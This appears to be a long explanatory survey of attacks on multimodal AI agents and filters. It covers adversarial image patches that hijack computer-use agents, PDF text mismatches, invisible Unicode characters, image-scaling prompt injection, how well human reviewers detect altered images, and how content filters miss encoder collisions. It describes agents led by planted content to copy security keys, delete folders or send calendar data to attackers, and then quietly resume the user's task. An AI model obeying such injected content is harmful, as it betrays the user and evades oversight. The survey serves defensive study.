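The model M turns the screenshot Iₜ, the user's task b and the history hₜ into a text yₜ. The parser P turns that text into an action aₜ. The action changes the computer's state from Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁ according to T, and the next screenshot shows the new state.

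The user writes only one of these inputs, b. The screenshot contains everything on the screen, including advertisements, strangers' posts and perhaps a wallpaper from the internet. The agent takes a new screenshot on every pass, and each action can open a page with more material from strangers. The model receives all of it as one picture, with no mark showing which pixels the user trusts. An image can also keep influencing the agent through the history after it has left the screen.

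An attacker usually controls only a small part of the screen, such as one picture on a web page. To make the agent act, that picture has to lead the model to write a command the action parser accepts.

### Malicious image patches

Aichberger and colleagues showed that altering part of a picture can do this. They put altered patches in the centre of a desktop background and in a picture posted on the social network Bluesky. Each patch took up about a seventh of the screen. They ran their tests in Windows Agent Arena, a simulated Windows computer for testing agents, mostly with an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2.

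They had full access to the model and adjusted each patch until the model wrote a complete malicious program. One program overloaded the computer and the other opened an explicit website. As with AudioHijack, the result is behavioural equivalence, not an embedding collision.

The researchers built some patches for a single task and screen, and others for every combination of 12 tasks and 12 screens. They then tested the patches on 12 new tasks and 12 new screens. An attack counted as a success only if the model wrote the malicious program exactly. The table gives the range of results across programs and settings at temperatures of 0 (the least random) and 1.

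| Patch and test | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Built for one task and screen; new tasks, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| Built for one task and screen; same task, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Built for many; new tasks and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Built for many; new tasks, screens and screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Built for many; new screens, after earlier steps by the agent | 42–67% | 38–45% |

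A patch built for one screen did not work on any other, but an attacker could overcome this by building it for many screens at once. The new screens still had some features in common with the ones used to build the patch. On the desktop, the icons moved but never covered the patch. On Bluesky, the surrounding posts changed but the altered post always came first. In the test with earlier steps, the agent found its own way to the site, and the researchers then added the patch to the screenshot.

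The choice of model limited the attack much more. One patch built for three versions of Llama 3.2 worked at least 92% of the time on each of them, even at a temperature of 1, but failed on a fourth version that the researchers had not used to build it. Jailbreak images also transfer poorly between models.

Aichberger and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a patch could make an agent repost the picture, so that it spreads from one user's agent to the next. Their success rates cover only the text the model writes, and a computer may not carry out everything in that text.

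### From the model's text to a real consequence

AgentHijack measured how often an attack gets past each stage of the loop. Liu and colleagues placed 700-by-500-pixel patches on two kinds of web page, a project page and a copy of a Chinese technical blog. They gave the agents harmless tasks, such as recording information about the computer, while trying to make them do something else. The 15 attack goals included copying a private security key, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service.

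With 15 goals, two pages and four harmless tasks, there were 120 cases for each of five agents, or 600 in total. The researchers used three measures:

- **Text (T-ASR):** the model's output contains the whole command that the attacker wants.
- **Action (TAPR):** the action parser recognises the output as the attacker's intended action.
- **Consequence (E2E-ASR):** a check of the computer afterwards confirms the intended change, for example that the folder no longer exists.

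| Model in the agent | Text | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The number of cases fell from 507 to 282 to 122. The first drop has two causes, which the figures don't separate. First, the researchers scored the text measure offline, on stored screenshots, but the other two on live web pages, where a browser may crop or compress a patch or shift the layout around it. Any of these changes can weaken the patch's effect. Second, even when the patch still influenced the model, the output was sometimes an explanation, a broken fragment of a command or an unrelated click, none of which the parser could turn into the action the attacker intended.

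The second drop happened after the parser accepted the action. An agent might type a command while the wrong window was active, do the steps in the wrong order or lack the permission it needed. UI-TARS produced the attacker's text every time offline, but it often clicked in the wrong place during real tasks and never caused the intended damage.

These failures gave the users some protection, but largely because the agents were bad at carrying out commands. An agent that follows its user's commands more reliably may also follow an attacker's more reliably. But the results don't establish this trend, since the larger Qwen model was hijacked less often than the smaller one.

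In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file to the attacker's folder, and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who only checked that the installation had worked would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Several conditions helped the attacker. The researchers built each patch with full access to the target model. All the harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, which the attack also needed. The perturbation budget was about 32/255. In the M-Attack-V2 study, people missed more than half of the altered images at half that budget, but nobody tested whether people would notice these patches.

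The patch also worked only in its original position. In a separate test, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts there and in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions, so an attacker who can't predict the layout of a user's screen would have trouble using this version of the attack. Random patches and harmless pictures did not produce the target text either, so the effect came from the patch's specific content.

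### A robot with altered landmarks

Embedding collisions can also cause actions directly. In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) attacked LM-Nav, which plans a robot's route from a written instruction. A language model picks out the landmarks in the instruction, such as a stop sign. CLIP then compares the landmarks' names with photos stored at points on a map, and a search program chooses a route past the best matches.

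The researchers faintly altered some of the stored photos. These changes moved the embeddings of photos along their chosen route closer to those of the landmark names, and moved the embeddings of competing photos further away. LM-Nav has no later model that interprets the embeddings or might refuse, so a close enough match changes the route.

The attack changed all 20 routes, but the robot reached the attacker's chosen end point on 90% of the routes in one environment and 30% in the other. LM-Nav adds up the scores for all the landmarks, so a high score for an earlier point could outweigh the score for the attacker's end point. The attack also requires access to the stored map, and getting that is harder than putting content on a web page.

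### When software shows one thing and passes on another

Some files mislead an agent without exploiting the encoder. In a display mismatch, software shows the person one version of a file and passes the model another, which the model may interpret correctly. An embedding collision, by contrast, can occur even when the person and the model start from the same pixels.

PDF files allow such mismatches because they store the instructions for drawing letters separately from the information that determines which characters a program gets when it searches or copies the text. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree, so a page can show the word "SAFE" while a program that extracts the text gets "FRAUD".

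*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) found 25 mismatches of this sort. Some files specify different text for words that are visible on the page. Others contain invisible text, such as white letters on a white page. Some have columns that a person reads across and the software reads down, and the rest have incomplete font information, which different programs fill in differently. A filter that looks for hidden text would miss many of these files because all their text is visible.

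The researchers tested seven commercial AI services through their official APIs. Every service was affected by at least 12 of the 25 mismatches, and GPT-5.4 by 21. A mismatch counted if it worked in any of ten attempts, but most that counted worked at least eight times. When the researchers removed the mismatches from the files, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

The attacker didn't need access to the models or knowledge of their encoders. The weakness was mainly in the software that reads PDFs. The same 15 mismatches affected three Anthropic models of different capability, while 21 affected GPT-5.4 when accessed through OpenAI and 17 when accessed through Microsoft's Azure. The planted texts were false claims and wrong answers rather than commands, so these tests show that the services gave users false information but not that they would obey hidden instructions.

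A developer can prevent most such mismatches by turning every page into an image and giving the model only the images. Gemini's web chat seemed to do this for shorter documents. None of the 25 mismatches worked on files of up to 80 pages, but 21 worked when the altered page came at the end of a 120-page file. Liu and Ming suggest that the service switches to text extraction for long documents to save money. After a partial repair, GPT-5.5 was no longer affected by three mismatches that hide text by shrinking it or placing it off the page, but 18 others still worked.

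Another option is to inspect the PDF before extracting its text. Once software has converted a page to plain text, a filter can no longer detect that some of it was invisible. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built a detector that uses both the file's structure and its text. It correctly classified 95.9% of 1,946 test files, half of which contained hidden instructions. The files were artificial one-page documents, and the researchers don't claim that the detector would do as well on real ones.

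Liu and Ming's scanner checks a PDF in under 0.3 seconds on average, while rendering the pages as images and reading the text back from them takes more than 20 seconds. But the scanner flagged suspicious fonts in 6.8% of ordinary academic papers. The researchers examined 30 of the flagged papers by hand, and all were harmless.

### Invisible characters

Typed text can also differ from what appears on the screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that most software doesn't display. Some of them correspond one to one with ordinary letters, so they can spell out a sentence that a person can't see but a model may be able to read.

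vict0ni, in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, describes a calendar invitation that looks normal to the person who opens it but reads differently to Gemini. The security company FireTail tested this trick on several chatbots in 2025. It worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Google declined to change Gemini because it considered the trick social engineering and therefore the user's responsibility, as TechRadar reports in *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. That is a lot to ask of users, who have no way of seeing the characters.

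An agent's tools can make the problem worse. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models 30 trivia questions containing hidden instructions to give a particular wrong answer, and collected 8,308 responses. Without a code-execution tool or a hint about the hidden text, the models followed the instructions at most 1.1% of the time. With only the tool, they followed them between 0% and 11% of the time. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions in one kind of invisible text every time, and GPT-5.2 followed those in another kind about 70% of the time.

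The highest rates overstate the danger from an ordinary document, because Graves put the hints in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A third party who can only alter a document can't change the system prompt. The rates do show that the models could decode the text and would often obey it.

The fix is to remove the invisible characters before the text reaches the model. By 2024, WordPress was removing one kind and Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability in Copilot, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024). A filter should keep some invisible characters, though, because some Indian scripts and emoji need them.

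### Images that change when they shrink

Resizing an image can also create a display mismatch. Suppose a program reduces an image to an eighth of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each 8-by-8 block. The other 63 pixels in each block have no effect on the smaller image. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels can choose what the model receives, while the full-sized image still looks mostly normal. Real programs usually combine several pixels, but they often weight some much more heavily than others.

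In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used this to hide written instructions from users of several Google products and the AI agent Genspark. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that runs in a terminal. Text that appeared only after the image was shrunk made the agent send the user's calendar data to an attacker. The agent didn't ask for confirmation because the default configuration of a connected service approved every action automatically.

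The researchers first had to work out how each system shrank its images, using test patterns such as checkerboards, but they didn't need to know anything about the encoder. An attacker may not need to study the shrinking method separately. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjusted images based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses and report a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that didn't adapt.

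Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image that the model receives. Shrinking images with anti-aliasing, which blends neighbouring pixels instead of skipping most of them, can also help. Reddy (2026) reports in the abstract of a conference talk that it stops the attack demonstrated there.

Blending doesn't stop every version of the attack. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) worked written instructions into the broad light and dark areas of textured scenes, such as dense leaves. These shapes survive blending. They counted an attack as successful if a model reported the instruction in the small image but not in the 512-by-512-pixel original. They didn't test whether people could see the words in the original.

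The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.8% when the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, but 17.7% at 128 pixels and 5.6% at 336. Two web agents also rarely acted on the instructions they read. One reported the hidden text in 68% of cases and the other in 30%, but each took a related harmful action only about 4% of the time, compared with about 2% for the baseline images.

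In a separate test on one open model, blurring, compression and other common kinds of processing left the attack's success rate almost unchanged at 67% to 69%. One detector compares each image at several sizes and rejects it if text appears only in the small versions. It reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 harmless images, but it has to examine ten versions of every image. The simplest precaution against this attack is not to shrink images to thumbnail size.

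### Why a collision is harder to repair

A developer can repair a display mismatch by giving the person and the model the same thing. The developer can give the model the page as it appears on the screen, delete invisible characters, and show the user the shrunken image. These repairs take effort and money, and some services have applied them only partly, but they don't require changing the model.

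None of these measures removes an embedding collision. If a developer shows the user the exact image that enters the encoder, a colliding dog photo still looks like a dog. The mismatch between what the user sees and what the model represents arises inside the encoder, so there is no second version of the file to reveal or delete. Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions can limit the damage from both kinds of attack, because it doesn't depend on finding the altered file.

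For now, display mismatches are probably the more practical way to attack a commercial agent, because they don't require access to the model. The malicious patches worked only on models that the researchers could inspect in full. But fixing one weakness may expose the other. When a developer turns PDF pages into images to keep out hidden text, every page passes through an encoder, and an attacker can try to alter the pictures on the page instead.

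## What can a human reviewer see?

A human reviewer may notice that someone has tampered with a picture, but still has to work out how the model will interpret it. A person who spots faint speckling on a dog photo doesn't know whether it comes from an attack, heavy compression or a phone's sharpening filter, or whether the model will describe a dog or an ambulance. Researchers have mostly tested separately whether people can notice alterations and whether they can predict the model's interpretation. How often people notice an alteration varies widely with the conditions, but they are usually poor at predicting the interpretation.

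### Noticing an alteration

Zhao and colleagues tested whether people could spot their M-Attack-V2 images, which make commercial models describe a different picture. They showed people 25 altered and 25 untouched images in random order and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". With a perturbation budget of 16/255, participants identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the untouched ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%.

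A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who flags every image will catch every altered one. Psychologists often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is about −2.05. Random guessing gives a d′ of 0. The participants' rates give a d′ of 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255. Halving the budget cut their ability to tell the images apart by about half, although the detection rate fell by only a third.

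The budget alone doesn't reliably predict how visible the changes are. In a second test, ten participants saw 40 images altered by four attack methods, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images made with AnyAttack and 54% of those made with SSA-CWA, both older methods, compared with 30% for M-Attack and 32% for M-Attack-V2. Because all 40 images were altered and everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the methods but aren't detection rates. The average size of the changes doesn't explain the ranking either, because SSA-CWA changed pixels slightly more than AnyAttack did.

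Visibility also depends on where the changes are. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, altered a square covering 14% of each image to make a classifier give a chosen label, such as "toaster". Their method selects an area that affects the classifier's output but has a busy texture, where people are less likely to notice changes. It also changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount, to avoid altering its basic colour. It sets no fixed limit on how much any pixel can change.

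In one study, 28 people with a background in machine learning viewed 20 pairs of images, each with an altered image and its original. For each pair, they could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked altered. They correctly picked the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs made with the new method, and in 94.5% of those made with an older method that kept changes within 16/255 inside the square.

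The 4.2% probably understates what people can perceive, because participants could answer "both clean" whenever they were unsure. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have given 50%. The obvious squares made with the older method may also have led them to expect something equally obvious. Still, participants saw the original image beside the altered one, and a reviewer seldom has the original.

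In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that people detected small changes much more often when the changes were spread over a whole image. They asked 330 people whether photos of birds had been altered. People almost always missed changes of 1/255, but they detected most changes of 4/255 and over 80% of changes of 8/255.

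| Study | Alteration | What helped participants | Altered images noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Whole image, 8/255 | They knew to look for changes | 27.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whole image, 16/255 | They knew to look for changes | 42% |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Whole image, 8/255 | They saw examples first, and several versions of each photo | Over 80% |
| Dutta and Zhang, older method | Square, 16/255 | They saw the original alongside | 94.5% |
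| Dutta and Zhang, new method | Square hidden in texture, no fixed limit | They saw the original alongside | 4.2% |

The results at 8/255 differ partly because Redgrave and Czajka made the task easier. They first showed participants an untouched photo and a strongly altered one. Each participant then saw five versions of each of ten bird photos, so they could learn what each photo looked like unaltered. Forty of the 50 images were altered, which favoured anyone who answered "perturbed" when unsure. The attack methods also differed, and the ranking test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this can matter a great deal. The 4.2% result shows that even direct comparison with the original may not help if the changes are well hidden.

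### Attacks without a pixel budget

An attacker can change thousands of pixels by a large amount, for example by recolouring a wall, and the result might still look like an ordinary photo. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) tested whether people accept such images as unmodified. It covered six attack methods, three that change colours and three that use an image generator to rework the picture.

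The 346 participants had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could recognise modified images. Each then rated 50 real images and 50 images altered by one method, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers would pass a method if its images scored within 0.2 points of the real ones on average. They used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that two averages are close, whereas an ordinary test might find no difference because it had too few participants.

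All six methods failed. Real images scored between 0.59 and 1.03 on average, depending on the experiment, and altered images scored between −1.69 and −0.52. Even for AdvPP, the most convincing method, the gap between real and altered images was 1.1 points, more than five times the permitted margin.

These attacks may have been unusually visible because their target was a classifier trained to resist small changes. AdvPP, the least visible method, fooled this classifier on only 8% of the images, while the most visible one, which often recoloured the whole picture, fooled it on 92%. In Fazlija and colleagues' figures, ranking the six methods by success gives nearly the same order as ranking them by visibility, although they conclude that success against the classifier and invisibility to people are unrelated. Six methods are too few to be sure, but fooling this classifier more often does seem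 to have required more visible changes.

The more convincing fakes also lowered people's ratings of real images. In the experiments with AdvPP and ACA, another generator-based method, real images scored 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the other four experiments. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also took longer, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Reviewers who know that convincing fakes are in circulation may therefore work more slowly and trust real images less.

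### Recognising what a network recognises

A reviewer who can predict how a model will interpret an image doesn't need to notice any tampering. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people can make this prediction for model metamers, which are images or sounds that differ from natural ones but produce nearly the same activations in a network. The term comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person.

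To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the numbers a natural image produced at a chosen stage of a network. They then started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same numbers at that stage. A metamer is much like an embedding collision, except that it starts from noise instead of a harmless photo, and the changes have no size limit. The researchers kept a metamer only if its numbers matched the original's far more closely than two random images' numbers would match each other, and the network put it in the same class as the original.

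People then sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers matched to the originals at an early stage of the network still resembled them. On metamers matched at a late stage, people's accuracy fell close to the 6% expected from guessing, while the networks recognised these metamers as well as natural images. This happened with all ten standard image networks the researchers tested. People's mistakes on late-stage metamers showed no reliable pattern, so their wrong answers did not indicate what the network recognised.

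The same was true of sound. Participants heard two-second clips and tried to identify the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. Metamers from the late stages of two speech-recognition networks sounded like noise, and people seldom recognised the words.

Training a network on deliberately altered images with the correct labels made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 networks trained this way, resistance to small alterations was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were. A network can therefore resist small alterations and still classify an unrecognisable image as a familiar object.

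A reviewer would probably stop a late-stage metamer because it looks like static, even without knowing whether the network would recognise it as a bird or a bear. A collision that starts from a dog photo is harder to catch because the reviewer sees no reason to look for another meaning.

### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, are more optimistic. They showed people images that had fooled image classifiers and asked them to guess the machine's label. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns, each of which a network had classified as a familiar object, such as a round golden blob labelled as a bagel. Participants chose between the network's label and a random label from another pattern, and picked the network's label 74% of the time.

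The researchers ran eight experiments with several kinds of image and found agreement above chance in all of them. When they offered all 48 labels at once, 88% of participants did better than chance. People also did well with small, visible patches of noise in the corner of a photo, some of which looked like miniature versions of the object the network recognised.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the 88% figure measures how many people beat chance, but not by how much. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average. The original analysis counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. The probability of k matches from pure guessing is

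P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)^k · (47/48)^(48−k)

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives a 36.4% chance of no matches and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% gives 45%, so nearly half of a group of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network.

The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the 48 images, well above the 2% expected from guessing. But none of the 335 participants who chose from all 48 labels matched it on half the images or more.

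Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much people relied on superficial clues. One pattern, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. If the alternatives are random, a volcano may be the only option that could plausibly be orange. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could share this feature. People's agreement with the network on ten images fell to 28.5%, compared with 49.8% for random alternatives and 25% for chance. The network had been over 99% confident in its labels when choosing from all 1,000.

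The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to be tempting, so the design itself would have lowered agreement somewhat. But agreement also dropped to chance in an experiment that didn't use such labels. The researchers generated new static-like images and asked people which of three best matched a given category. People did no better than guessing, and no image scored significantly above chance. In another experiment, people did slightly worse than chance at choosing among competing labels for images that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks. So an image that transfers well between networks isn't necessarily easier for people to interpret.

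Both groups agree that people sometimes do better than chance. Average agreement matters more to a reviewer, who has to be right about a particular image and doesn't get a short list of labels that includes the answer. Practice may help a little, since Zhou and Firestone's participants got better at matching static-like images to labels during the experiment. But Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the label when an attacker makes tiny changes to every pixel of a photo, and most of the collisions that would concern a reviewer are of this kind.

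### A small effect on human choices

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested such changes on people. The researchers made two versions of a photo, for example of an omelette. One version pushed image classifiers towards an unrelated class, such as "cat", and the other pushed them towards a different unrelated class. Participants could look at both versions for as long as they liked before choosing which was more cat-like.

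People chose the version that the classifiers favoured slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Even at a budget of 2/255, they did so on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images. The effect on people grew with the budget and, with nearly 400 participants, is unlikely to be a fluke. Asking about the other class changed people's choices, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted image.

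This sensitivity is far too weak to help a reviewer. At a 52% success rate, a reviewer would need about 2,500 judgements to score two standard errors above chance. They would also need a second version of the photo and the name of the class to look for. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a single altered image showed, people still identified the original object with few mistakes, even at 16/255.

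### A queue of 10,000 images

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 images, of which 10 are altered. At the rates that Zhao and colleagues measured at 16/255, the reviewer catches 42% of the altered images, or 4.2 on average, and misses nearly six. The reviewer also flags 2% of the 9,990 unaltered images, or about 200, which is about 48 for every altered image caught.

If p is the share of images that are altered, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the number of innocent images flagged for each altered one caught is

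(1 − p)·f / (p·h)

The table compares this case with four others. The "more suspicious" reviewer has the same sensitivity, d′ = 1.85, but flags images on weaker evidence to catch 80% of the altered ones. Under the bell-curve model, this raises the false-alarm rate to about 16%. The rows with two reviewers assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Review | Altered images caught, out of 10 | Innocent images flagged | Innocent images per altered one caught |
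|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 16/255 | 4.2 | 200 | 48 |
| One reviewer, 8/255 | 2.7 | 689 | 252 |
| One more suspicious reviewer, 16/255 | 8.0 | 1,560 | 195 |
| Two reviewers, either can flag, 16/255 | 6.6 | 396 | 60 |
| Two reviewers, both must flag, 16/255 | 1.8 | 4 | 2 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree removes almost all the false alarms but lets through more than eight of the ten altered images. A second reviewer probably helps less than the table suggests, because an image that is hard for one person to judge is likely to be hard for the other too.

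The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it varied between groups of participants with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A rate of 0.4% would mean about 10 unaltered images flagged for each altered one caught, and a rate of 3.6% would mean about 86. Participants also knew they were looking for alterations, and half of their images were altered. A reviewer who encounters one altered image in a thousand would probably become less attentive.

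The work is also slow. Participants in the *SCOOTER* experiments needed about 18 to 24 minutes for 106 images and some preliminary checks. At that pace, one person would need roughly 28 to 37 hours to review the queue, and would end up with about 204 flagged images and no way of telling by eye which four were attacks.

### Where human review still helps

Human review works best against attacks that leave something visibly odd, such as static, a pattern, written instructions or a visual puzzle.

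If a trusted original is available, people shouldn't have to compare the two images by eye. Software can subtract one from the other and reveal every changed pixel, including those in the squares that people noticed only 4.2% of the time. But a trusted original rarely exists for a picture that a stranger has uploaded.

A reviewer could also compare the image with the model's description of it, since people are good at recognising what an ordinary photo shows. If the photo shows a dog and the model describes an ambulance, something is wrong, whether or not the alteration is visible. None of the experiments above tested this check, so its error rates are unknown. Ordinary model mistakes would also cause false alarms.

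A model can also describe an image correctly but respond incorrectly to another prompt. This often happened with the images that Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar built to force one answer from Qwen3-VL. The reviewer should therefore also see the model's response to the user's actual request.

Reviewers would waste much less time if automated screening first removed most of the unaltered images. If screening raised the share of altered images from one in a thousand to one in ten, the same reviewer would flag fewer than one unaltered image for every two altered ones. The reviewer would still miss 58% of the altered images in the queue, as well as any that the screening had wrongly removed.

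## When does a content filter miss what the model responds to?

Automated screening could remove most of a reviewer's queue, but a content filter can miss harmful inputs much as a reviewer can. It fails when it interprets an input as something harmless but the model interprets the same input as something harmful.

Suppose an attacker alters a dog photo so that its embedding in the model matches that of a forbidden item, then asks, "How do I make this?" The table shows how four filter designs should handle this request and an image containing a harmful request in legible text.

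| Filter | Disguised dog photo | Harmful request written in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Misses it | Misses it |
| Text extraction, then a text filter | Misses it | Catches it if the extraction works |
| Image classifier with its own encoder | Usually misses it | Depends on its training |
| Filter that shares the model's encoder | Catches it if the match is close and the filter recognises the forbidden item | Depends on its training |

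### Filters that work from text

Most filters for conversations with AI still accepted only text in 2024, according to *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a Meta filter that also accepts images. Other filters that accept images have followed, but *ProGuard* (2025) describes their risk categories and training data as still skewed toward text.

A text-only filter can't judge "How do I make this?" when "this" is in an image, and the problem can arise without an attacker. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how to prepare and serve a dish. The question is harmless if the photo shows fresh food but harmful if the food is spoiled. Asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless.

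One test uses groups of four cases, which combine a safe or hazardous scene with a request to describe or to act. Only one case in each group is unsafe. A rule that uses only the text or only the image can rank that case first in at most half of the groups. Simple classifiers that used both, working from the internal states of two open models, ranked it first in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups. When the image and text were encoded separately, the classifiers ranked it first in 93.0% and 85.9%. So a filter needs both inputs, but it may not need a model that has processed them together.

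Ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness. In another of their tests, each photo appeared once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one. A classifier given a blank grey image instead of the photo still scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the wording showed which requests were harmful. A text-only filter would score very well on such a test.

The second design extracts any writing from the image and passes it to a text filter. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) note in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* that this works against harmful requests written in images but not against altered pixels. For example, it would miss the disguised dog photo, which contains no writing to extract.

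A filter that reads extracted text would also miss some visible requests. In Azulay and colleagues' symbol cipher, one image is a legend that pairs symbols with words, including decoys, and a second image spells out the request in symbols alone. Text extraction would return the legend's words but not the sentence. In another attack, they replaced a harmful word on a book cover or sign with a harmless one, and models often inferred the original from the rest of the design. The extracted text would contain only the harmless word.

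Having the model itself transcribe an image doesn't always reveal a harmful request written in it. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that LLaVA couldn't read out one such request. They then took the list of numbers for each of the image's 576 patches, after the projection layer, and looked up the closest word or part of a word in the language model's vocabulary. The results included "method", "illegal" and "organ", which suggests that some of the request's meaning had reached the language model anyway. The evidence is thin, since every patch has a closest word and a few relevant ones could turn up by chance. A comparison with unrelated images would show how often that happens.

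A filter could also use a written description of the whole image, but its success would depend on the encoder in the program that writes the description. If that program used the model's own encoder, it would probably describe the forbidden item, and the text filter could block it. With a different encoder, it would probably describe a dog.

### An image classifier with its own encoder

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is a classifier that takes an image and a written policy and estimates whether the image violates the policy. On Google's own test of dangerous content, it caught 91.9% of the violations, and 95.6% of the images it flagged were real violations. It processes one image at a time, without the surrounding conversation. Google also excludes from the classifier's scope harm that arises when text laid over an image changes the image's meaning.

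A classifier whose encoder differs from the model's will probably find a dog in the disguised dog photo, which is correct. Whether the encoders differ depends on which filter is paired with which model. *JailDAM* (2025) uses CLIP to compare inputs with stored harmful concepts, so it could share an encoder with LLaVA, which also uses CLIP, but not with a model that uses a different encoder.

An experiment on false alarms gives an idea of how much a different encoder matters. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photos to make four guard models, AI models that serve as content filters, classify them as unsafe. They moved each photo's embedding towards those of many unsafe images in one guard's encoder, and adjusted the photo directly to make that guard answer "unsafe". With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the targeted guard flagged the photos 76% to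 86% of the time, while the other three flagged them 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The researchers attribute the other guards' low rates to their different encoders.

If the first encoder belonged to the model instead of a guard, the photos would resemble unsafe content to the model, and a filter with another encoder would flag fewer than 4% of them. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers also tuned the photos to one guard's verdict, and that tuning may transfer especially badly.

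An attacker who can't inspect the model has a harder time evading such a filter, because an image built to transfer, like those of M-Attack-V2, may well resemble its target in the filter's encoder too. But an attacker who has both encoders can try to match the forbidden item in the model's encoder while staying close to the original dog photo in the filter's.

### A filter that shares the model's encoder

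Some filters come from the same family as the model they protect. Meta made Llama Guard 3 Vision by training its Llama 3.2 vision model further. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists other examples, including Llama Guard 4, which Meta cut down from Llama 4 Scout, and SafeLLaVA, which adds a guard module to LLaVA. Models with a common origin may still have different encoders, since further training can change them.

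It is natural to expect a filter with the model's encoder to have the model's blind spots. For a true collision with harmful content, however, the shared encoder helps the filter. Let f be the encoder, x the disguised photo, x* the forbidden picture and t the accompanying text. If a filter g works only from the embedding and the text, then

f(x) = f(x*) implies g(f(x), t) = g(f(x*), t)

The filter therefore classifies the disguised photo the same way as the forbidden picture, so it can miss the photo only if it would also miss the picture itself.

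For a near match, the result depends on how confidently the filter would have flagged the original. Suppose the filter calculates a score s(z) = w·z + b from an embedding z, where w is a fixed list of weights and b a fixed number. The two scores can then differ by at most

‖w‖ · ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖

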